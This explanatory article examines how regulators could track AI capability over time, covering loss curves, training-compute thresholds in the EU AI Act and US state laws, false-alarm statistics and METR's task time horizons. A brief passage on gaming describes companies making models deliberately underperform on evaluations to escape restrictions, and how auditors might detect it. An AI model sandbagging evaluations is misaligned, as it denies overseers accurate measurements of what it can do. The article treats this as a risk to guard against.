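# How to build long-running measures of AI capability and risk that regulators can track

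## What makes a measurement series usable by a regulator

A measurement series is the same quantity measured repeatedly over time by a stated method, so that people can compare its values. Governments rely on such series in many areas. Central banks follow inflation, for example, and transport departments count traffic before they plan roads. Comparable series for artificial intelligence (AI) are new. Researchers and companies publish figures on the computation used to train models, the length of the tasks that AI systems complete, scores on collections of tests, and reported accidents and misuse. Some regulators and companies now want to attach duties to these figures, which requires the figures to meet stricter conditions than if they only informed readers.

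In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, published one candidate for such a series: the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. Kaplan (2026) replied for the rival company Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with Anthropic's own loss curve and a list of reservations.

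Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, its loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

and its perplexity, another way of expressing the same thing, is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower values mean better prediction. Researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, but sees drawbacks in it as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stop at the agreed loss and go on making its model more capable.

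### Indicators and triggers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Applying it the same way to successive models produces a series. An indicator is a series that informs a regulator's judgement without forcing any action. A trigger is a stated value or rate of change in a series at which an obligation or action begins. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published are indicators, and Pachocki's limits would turn them into triggers.

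Many laws set a threshold and give more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a simple decision rule. US banks with at least $250 billion in assets, for example, face heightened supervision. Most AI rules so far apply the threshold to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

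People disagree about whether AI capability series should trigger regulatory action at all. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, advise against automatic "trip wires". They note that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests that were supposed to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Regulators struggle to choose the right threshold in advance, experts argue about what it means once a model reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. The same history could also be an argument for automatic triggers, since milestones that don't oblige anyone to act are easy to ignore. Sarma and colleagues do want concrete triggers for *reassessment*, for instance when AI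 systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or when they substantially automate more than half of AI research.

Much of this disagreement goes away once it is clear what the trigger sets off. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that capability indicators could prompt a new assessment of a model, in addition to reviews at fixed dates. A series that triggers a halt to training has to be much better than one that triggers an assessment, because an unnecessary halt could make a company lose its market position, while an unnecessary assessment wastes some expert time.

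A trigger on a level takes effect when a measure reaches a stated value. For example, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a rule under which companies could use only models below a certain score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to help with AI research. The ECI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page. A trigger on a rate of change would take effect when the ECI score rose by more than a stated number of points in a year, whatever its level.

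A threshold based on the level of a measure requires the regulator to know beforehand which value is dangerous. A threshold based on the rate of change does not, but it needs at least two comparable readings and a scale on which a point means the same thing everywhere. Rises from 45 to 55 percent and from 88 to 98 percent on a test are both ten points, but they may represent different amounts of progress. If the method changes between two readings, the effect of that change also looks like progress.

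AI Futures Project prefers a rule without any capability score, under which companies could use only models that finished training about nine months earlier. But waiting periods do not always avoid measurement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legal "speed limits" on AI that improves AI, and Anthropic, which Amodei leads, has begun a small voluntary version. The company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that two weeks is hopelessly short. Applying the condition also requires measurement, because someone has to decide which models advance the frontier, on what scale and by how much.

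### What the series has to be like

The series must first be relevant to the harm that the rule addresses. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that governments must track capabilities to know when to restrain AI development, concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmark scores may not reflect how much research and development AI actually does. They propose tracking measures such as how researchers spend their time. A relevant series can still be useless to a regulator for any of six reasons.

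The method behind a measure may differ between companies or change over time. If two companies compute loss on different texts, or divide text into tokens differently, their figures can't be compared directly. Even careful improvements to a method cause problems. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method for the index that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. This helps researchers, but a law that capped models at a particular ECI score would have to specify which version of the calculation applies.

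The best models may reach the top of a test's scale. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, dates from 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43 percent and human experts about 90. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, and the best models then bunched in the high 80s, as Sarma and colleagues recount. This is called saturation, which happens when the best models solve nearly all of a test's tasks, so the test no longer separates them. A trigger has to be set well below that level.

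Outsiders may be unable to check the figure. The evaluation organisation METR examined how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Readers get METR's conclusions about risk and a table of what the evaluators could and could not discuss, but they cannot redo the reasoning. A regulator with its own access might manage without public data, but a court or a rival company that wanted to contest a decision could not. Leaving the measurement to the regulated firm is also risky. Bommasani and colleagues warn, citing earlier AI policy in New York, that when companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it does not.

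A layperson should also be able to understand the unit. A legislator who hears that perplexity fell from 6 to 5 learns nothing about whether a model can help with a cyberattack. A series measured in hours of human work, such as the time horizon (how long people need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts), is easier to discuss in a hearing, even if the number is just as uncertain.

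A regulator also needs results while there is still time to act on them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want every finding to come with the conditions under which it remains valid. Under Anthropic's 14-day wait, a score that took a month to produce would arrive after the restriction had ended. An annual report, though fine for planning research budgets, would be nearly worthless for a restriction that short.

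Finally, companies may game the measure. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LM Arena, a public leaderboard, that differed substantially from the version it released. If high scores bring restrictions, companies also have an incentive to make their models deliberately underperform, and AI Futures Project expects some to try. It thinks auditors could probably catch them by training the model further on the tested tasks and by reviewing the company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

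### Where the requirements conflict

No series can have all of these properties in full. If the tasks are public, anyone can rerun the test or train on it. In one study that Sarma and colleagues cite, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in MMLU 57 percent of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data. Keeping the tasks secret reduces that problem but requires everyone to trust the people who hold them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, some sample tasks and every score, and to have a body that no developer pays keep the remaining tasks secret.

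A frozen test produces comparable values until it saturates. A test with fresh questions every month lasts longer and is harder to train on, but each new batch may be slightly easier or harder than the last. Replacing a test completely breaks the series, because values from before and after the change are not comparable. Legislators should therefore include a procedure for replacing the measure in the rule. Bommasani and colleagues insist that policymakers need a way to change the metric itself, as well as the number attached to it.

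Measures that are easier to check are also often less relevant. A rule for "AI systems that accelerate the development of their successors" describes the worry well, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that regulators would depend on company reports they cannot easily verify. A cap on the total computation a model uses while running is easier to verify, but it will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Timing makes this worse, because the measures available early enough to help prevent harm tend to be the ones least closely related to it. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can obtain test results only once there is a model to test, and learns the effects on society only after release.

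### False alarms and misses

Any trigger based on an imperfect measurement can fire because of noise when nothing important has happened (a false alarm) or fail to fire when the real value has crossed the threshold (a miss).

Suppose a duty applies to models at or above 100 points on some index, and each reading differs from the true value by a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. A model with a true value of 94 should be exempt, but 6.7 percent of its readings will be 100 or more, because an error of at least +6 points (1.5 standard deviations) occurs that often. A model with a true value of 104 should be covered, but 15.9 percent of its readings will be below 100.

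| Rule | False alarm (true value 94) | Miss (true value 104) |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, trigger at 100 | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| One reading, trigger at 104 | 0.6% | 50% |
| Average of two independent readings, trigger at 100 | 1.7% | 7.9% |

Moving the trigger reduces false alarms or missed alarms only by increasing the other, while better measurement reduces both. Small error rates also add up across models. A regulator who takes one reading of each of twelve models, all with a true value of 94, has a 56 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

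Rates are noisier than levels because a rate is the difference between two readings, and each has its own error. Here each reading's error has a standard deviation of 4 points, so the standard deviation of the difference is 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points. If the index's true rise is 5 points a year and the trigger is set at 10, measurement error will cause a false alarm in 19 percent of years. If the regulator checks every six months to get an earlier warning, with the trigger at 5 points and a true rise of 2.5, 33 percent of checks will produce a false alarm.

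How many false alarms to accept depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and the two kinds of harm are hard to compare. Sarma and colleagues observe that the harm from acting too late is vivid and easy to attribute, whereas the harm from acting too early is spread across compliance costs that favour large firms and research that nobody pursued and nobody can count. *The Closing Window* argues that governments should step in before anyone develops directly catastrophic systems. In the example, that means setting the trigger below the dangerous value and accepting more false alarms. A lower trigger is easier to defend if the first consequence of crossing it is a closer look at the model.

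### Early proposals for government monitoring

The idea of governments keeping such series predates the current argument about pacing AI. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) compared AI with inflation and traffic, where officials have routine data, and complained that governments learned about AI by convening experts, which was slow and haphazard. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time. In facial recognition, their example, a 2018 research project called Gender Shades showed that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and a year later the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred systems. Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of results instead of periodic audits like these.

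Several public trackers already existed. OpenAI researchers had published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of the computation used to produce notable AI results, in 2018. The Partnership on AI had launched a database of AI incidents in 2020, Stanford University's AI Index counted publications and compared countries, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, ran an AI policy observatory. Whittlestone and Clark worried that series run by think tanks and companies might not last. Amazon, for instance, had run an annual contest for warehouse robots from 2015 to 2017 and then dropped it. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the objectives and keep the core data themselves, and predicted that private interests would otherwise fund measurement to suit their own ends.

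Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments test only what an ordinary customer could buy, without privileged access to companies. Amodei now wants legislation that goes further and places outside evaluators inside the companies. For early warning, Whittlestone and Clark looked to the inputs of AI development. A language model's potential impact grew with the computation that went into it, so a government that knew where the most computing power was in use would have some idea of who was about to build the most capable systems.

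## Training compute as a trend and as a legal threshold

Most AI thresholds so far are based on training compute. It is also one of the longest data series on AI, with estimates for systems as far back as 1950. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

### How researchers estimate it

Some developers publish the figure. For most other models, the public number comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that describes its methods in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. It prefers to count the operations directly. A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes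 six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. One pass through that data takes 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold in European law. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula includes only the active parameters.

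The other main method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that they reach in practice. Utilisation in large training runs is usually 30 to 50 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second, and Epoch AI assumes 30 percent utilisation:

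2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

With 50 percent utilisation the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22, so a wrong guess about utilisation doesn't matter much. The number format can matter more, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. For MedBERT, a medical model whose developers did not report the format, assuming the wrong format could change the estimate by a factor of four.

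Many companies now publish neither their models' parameter counts nor the hardware used to train them. In these cases, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from how much compute other models needed to reach similar benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the European threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. These estimates also can't be used as evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores, because the method assumes that it does.

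Even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" have a 90 percent interval of a factor of three in each direction. A confident estimate of 2 × 10^25 therefore means roughly 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, a range that includes the European threshold. The developer can calculate the number far more precisely from its own training logs. Public estimates are good enough to show a trend over several years, but a regulator deciding about one model near the threshold needs the developer's records.

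### How fast it is growing

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The 90 percent interval for the growth rate is four to six times a year. Epoch AI's earlier *Training compute of frontier AI models* used data up to May 2024 and recommended a figure of four to five times a year, so the estimate has been fairly stable.

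At fivefold growth a year, frontier training compute rises tenfold every 17 months. The first model above 10^25 FLOP was GPT-4, released in March 2023. The first above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI released 23 months later.

It is less clear whether the trend has held recently. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Another year of fivefold growth would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 may have been ahead of the trend, other companies may have trained larger models without publishing enough for an estimate, or growth in single training runs may have slowed. Regulators cannot tell from public data which explanation is right, which is a weakness of a series that depends on what companies choose to disclose.

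The count of models above each threshold has the same problem. Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP as of June 2025, and another 22 that were probably below that threshold but might be above it. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had central estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. Eight of the 33, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical estimate.

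These counts are now well out of date. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that developers announced about two models a month above 10^25 during 2024. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more would probably pass that threshold within months. For 10^26, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected a median of about 30 models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The range for 2027 ran from 10 models if investment disappointed to 80 if it boomed. Epoch AI counted only notable models and treated all versions built on one training run as a single model, so a regulator who counts every version separately would get a higher number.

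### The thresholds in law

Four prominent rules have used training compute, with thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence of exceeding it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test the model, reduce risks, report incidents and secure it | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
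| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Public disclosure about safety and incident reports, with more duties for large companies | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Published safety plans and incident reports from large companies | Signed in December 2025; due to apply from January 2027 |

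The US order, which President Biden issued in October 2023, also covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster exactly at that limit would need about 12 days at full speed to reach 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order before it had produced a data series of any length. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) nevertheless regards the order as proof that governments can administer such reporting, although nobody tested whether the reports would stay accurate if a company had reason to cheat.

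California and New York combine the compute threshold with company size. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's law, since amended to resemble California's, uses the same figure. The revenue threshold keeps a university or a start-up out of the strictest category even if it trains a very large model. California's definition of training compute explicitly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

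The EU's threshold works as a presumption that a company can contest. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will meet it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notification must include the estimated compute and how it was estimated. The provider can argue at the same time that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones and should be exempt. If the Commission agrees, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the day the model met the threshold, so a company can't delay them by filing a weak objection.

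The Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, give a much lower indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help decide whether a model is a general-purpose AI model.

### How the EU can move its line

Under paragraph 3 of *Article 51*, whose official text is on the European Commission's page, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. It does so through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission has mentioned both adjusting the number and introducing additional thresholds as possible changes.

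The procedure has no formula or fixed review date, and so far it has not changed the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note then listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026 and gave lower priority to work on systemic-risk criteria. In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The EU amended other parts of the AI Act in July, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. In September, Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed 10^25 as the threshold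 in force.

Erben and colleagues have proposed raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 floating-point operations, and reviewing it periodically. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the increase would offset 17 months of growth, so the reviews matter more than the new number.

The Commission can also designate models below the threshold one at a time. Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, allows it to do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel is in place, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair. The criteria for designation are in Annex XIII of the Act and include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and its number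 of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. California therefore has a fixed schedule for recommending changes, which the EU lacks, but a slower process for adopting them.

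### Advantages, and the trouble with checking

Because developers can estimate training compute in advance, a rule can apply before there is a model to steal or misuse. Compute also has no maximum score, so it cannot saturate as MMLU did. A figure in FLOP from 2020 means the same thing in 2026.

Large training runs need buildings, electricity and specialised chips, so they are hard to hide completely. But the EU and the US have relied on the figures that companies report, and neither has an independent technical way to verify them, as Ansari points out. Cloud providers already keep billing records that show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but one provider's records don't cover a company's own data centres or work split among several providers. Software has recognised AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, although nobody has systematically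 tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Chips with tamper-resistant counters of their own operations would provide better evidence. They would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread, and by then the largest training runs could be far above any compute threshold in current law.

### A fixed line and two moving targets

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Epoch AI's test of its benchmark method contains an example. DeepSeek-v2 used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but its scores were those of a typical model with 4.6 × 10^24. The opposite also happens. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

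Efficiency gains can also distort the compute estimates in the series. Inflection said that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 percent of the compute used for GPT-4. Given Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold. Epoch AI instead entered 1.0 × 10^25 because the model outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much. But efficiency gains can produce a better model without more compute, so the better performance doesn't show that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as Inflection-2.

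Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a legal compute threshold over time, while growth in training compute is a reason to raise it. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. An ability that required 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would then require about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. Legislators who wanted to cover every model with that ability would have to lower the threshold each year. If they wanted to cover only the few most advanced models, they would have to raise it as training compute grows.

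The AI Act mostly takes the second approach, because it defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. Raising the threshold would be consistent with that definition, but it would also release the providers of some models from their duties even though those models are no less capable than before. This is defensible if society has had time to prepare for what those models can do. It is harder to defend for an ability such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, which is still dangerous after more advanced models appear.

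### What counts as training

The formula of six operations per parameter per token fits pretraining but not reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from some of them. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter per token, and developers may discard much of the text, so nobody can work out the total compute from the size of a dataset. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately from its main figure, while California's law adds the two together. Epoch AI's main figure and the legal total can therefore diverge as companies use more compute in the later stages of training.

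Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could train it further using more compute than the systemic-risk threshold without taking on a provider's duties. The rule exempts the many businesses that make small changes, but it also lets companies that start from the largest models do more additional training before those duties apply.

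Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, could have been an even easier way around the threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the guidelines address this by also counting the original model's training compute. This works when the regulator knows which model the small one learned from. A developer that quietly used a competitor's outputs has little reason to disclose it, and probably doesn't know how much compute went into the competitor's model.

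### The inference objection

A model can often do more if it gets more compute during inference, which is its use after training. For instance, it can reason for longer or make several attempts. A model that solves a problem in 10 percent of independent attempts has an 88 percent chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. For someone who can check which answer is right, the extra attempts make the system far more useful without changing its training compute.

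None of the current rules attaches a duty to inference compute, which Ansari considers their clearest gap. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at inference. The actual reduction probably varies a lot between tasks. Repeated attempts help most where answers are easy to check, as in programming and mathematics. But the effect of inference compute is large enough that Epoch AI refused to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as o1 from their benchmark scores.

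The objection is also becoming more important. The capacity of the world's AI chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026. The researcher Sara Hooker goes further and argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is too unstable for thresholds to be sensible.

A threshold for inference compute would be hard to write. Each model has a single figure for training compute, but its inference compute varies by user and task and can increase a year after release. Measuring it would require monitoring how customers use the model, which raises privacy problems that counting operations in a training run does not.

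### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these objections. They argue that regulators should use compute only to choose which models to examine, then decide what to do based on the examination. Ansari also concludes that thresholds are useful for this purpose but insufficient for anything more. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds in general imperfect but often necessary.

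A compute threshold saves regulators a lot of work by limiting how many models they need to test. When Epoch AI's database contained more than 3,700 models, its list of those above 10^25 FLOP had 33 entries, few enough for a regulator to test. The saving shrinks as more models exceed the threshold, and 235 models above 10^26 FLOP in 2030 would be a heavy load for any agency.

The EU's threshold fits this role better than a simple cutoff would because it allows both kinds of error to be corrected. A provider can contest the presumption if its model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The first correction will probably work better than the second. A company facing an unnecessary burden has a strong incentive to contest it and holds the evidence it needs, whereas a company with a powerful model just below the threshold has no reason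 to draw attention to it. The scientific panel therefore has to identify such models by other means, such as their results on capability tests.

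## How long a task AI agents can complete

The best-known capability series for AI agents measures how long a task they can complete. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. METR publishes a time horizon for each agent it tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent should succeed with a given probability, usually 50 percent. If an agent has a 50 percent horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

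### How METR produces the number

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, used 170 of these tasks. Of those, 97 came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. The researchers wrote the other 66, which are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. These short tasks made it possible to measure models from before 2023.

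| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from a list of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a financial testing tool for graphics chips, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

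Software scores every attempt automatically. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, and it added much longer ones in November.

METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take. The people generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The 2025 study used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of very slow attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no human times and estimated the length themselves.

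In the 2025 study, each agent attempted each task about eight times. METR's more recent procedure uses six attempts. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure, so for tasks scored on a continuous scale, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. Testing one model takes at least one to two weeks.

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, which it fits to each agent's results separately:

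p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the predicted probability of success, t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and h is the agent's 50 percent horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that twenty variations on one problem don't dominate the result.

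The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) rearranges the equation into

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80 percent success rate, 1/p − 1 is 1/0.8 − 1, or one quarter. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 1 therefore has an 80 percent horizon of 8 × 1/4 = 2 hours. With a lower slope, the difference between the two horizons is larger.

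| Success rate | Horizon with slope 1 | Horizon with slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 90% | 53 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

In the 2025 study, 80 percent horizons were one-sixth to one-quarter as long as 50 percent horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

Nobody has measured a 99 percent horizon, so the bottom row of the table is only a calculation. Thomas Kwa, one of the study's main authors, explained in a January note for METR (2026) that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors in them. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98 percent, so every model's 99 percent horizon would come out as zero.

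The success rate a regulator should use depends on the harm. A criminal who can retry a failed cyberattack may need an agent that succeeds only 50 percent of the time, or less. A hospital that wants to rely on an agent's work without checking it needs a success rate far higher than 80 percent.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines a simple explanation for why agents succeed less often at longer tasks, which is that they have the same chance of going wrong in every minute of work the task would take a human. The probability of success would then be p = (1/2)^(t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 8 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of about 2 hours 35 minutes, close to the 2 hours in the logistic example.

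The logistic curve also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by estimating from the data how difficulty changes with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but a trigger based on growth in the horizon would treat these two tenfold increases as equal.

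### The 2025 study and its trend

Kwa and colleagues published the first version of their study in March 2025 and later added OpenAI's o3 model. They measured 12 leading models released since 2019. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, the oldest, to about 110 minutes for o3, an increase of nearly twelve doublings.

To get a growth rate, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date:

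ln h = a + b × release date

The doubling time, ln 2 / b, was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80 percent horizon doubled every 204 days. The most recent models were above the trend line, which suggested that progress had sped up in 2024.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. If METR happens to pick tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too high by a similar factor, and the growth rate barely changes. The false-alarm calculations for rates of change assumed that the errors in two readings were independent. Here the models share much of the error, and the shared part cancels in comparisons on the same tasks. Kwa still defends the long-run slope as the study's most important result, and advises against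 caring whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the previous best.

The length of task AI agents can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports this finding in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

### What the number does not mean

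According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it takes a person. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so they don't have to work unattended for a week to finish one of these.

Each long task also has to be a single piece of work, not a collection of shorter, independent ones. METR means work such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault and later steps depend on what the person has already learned. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

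An agent with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 fails at an employer's new two-hour job, having it try again will therefore often not help.

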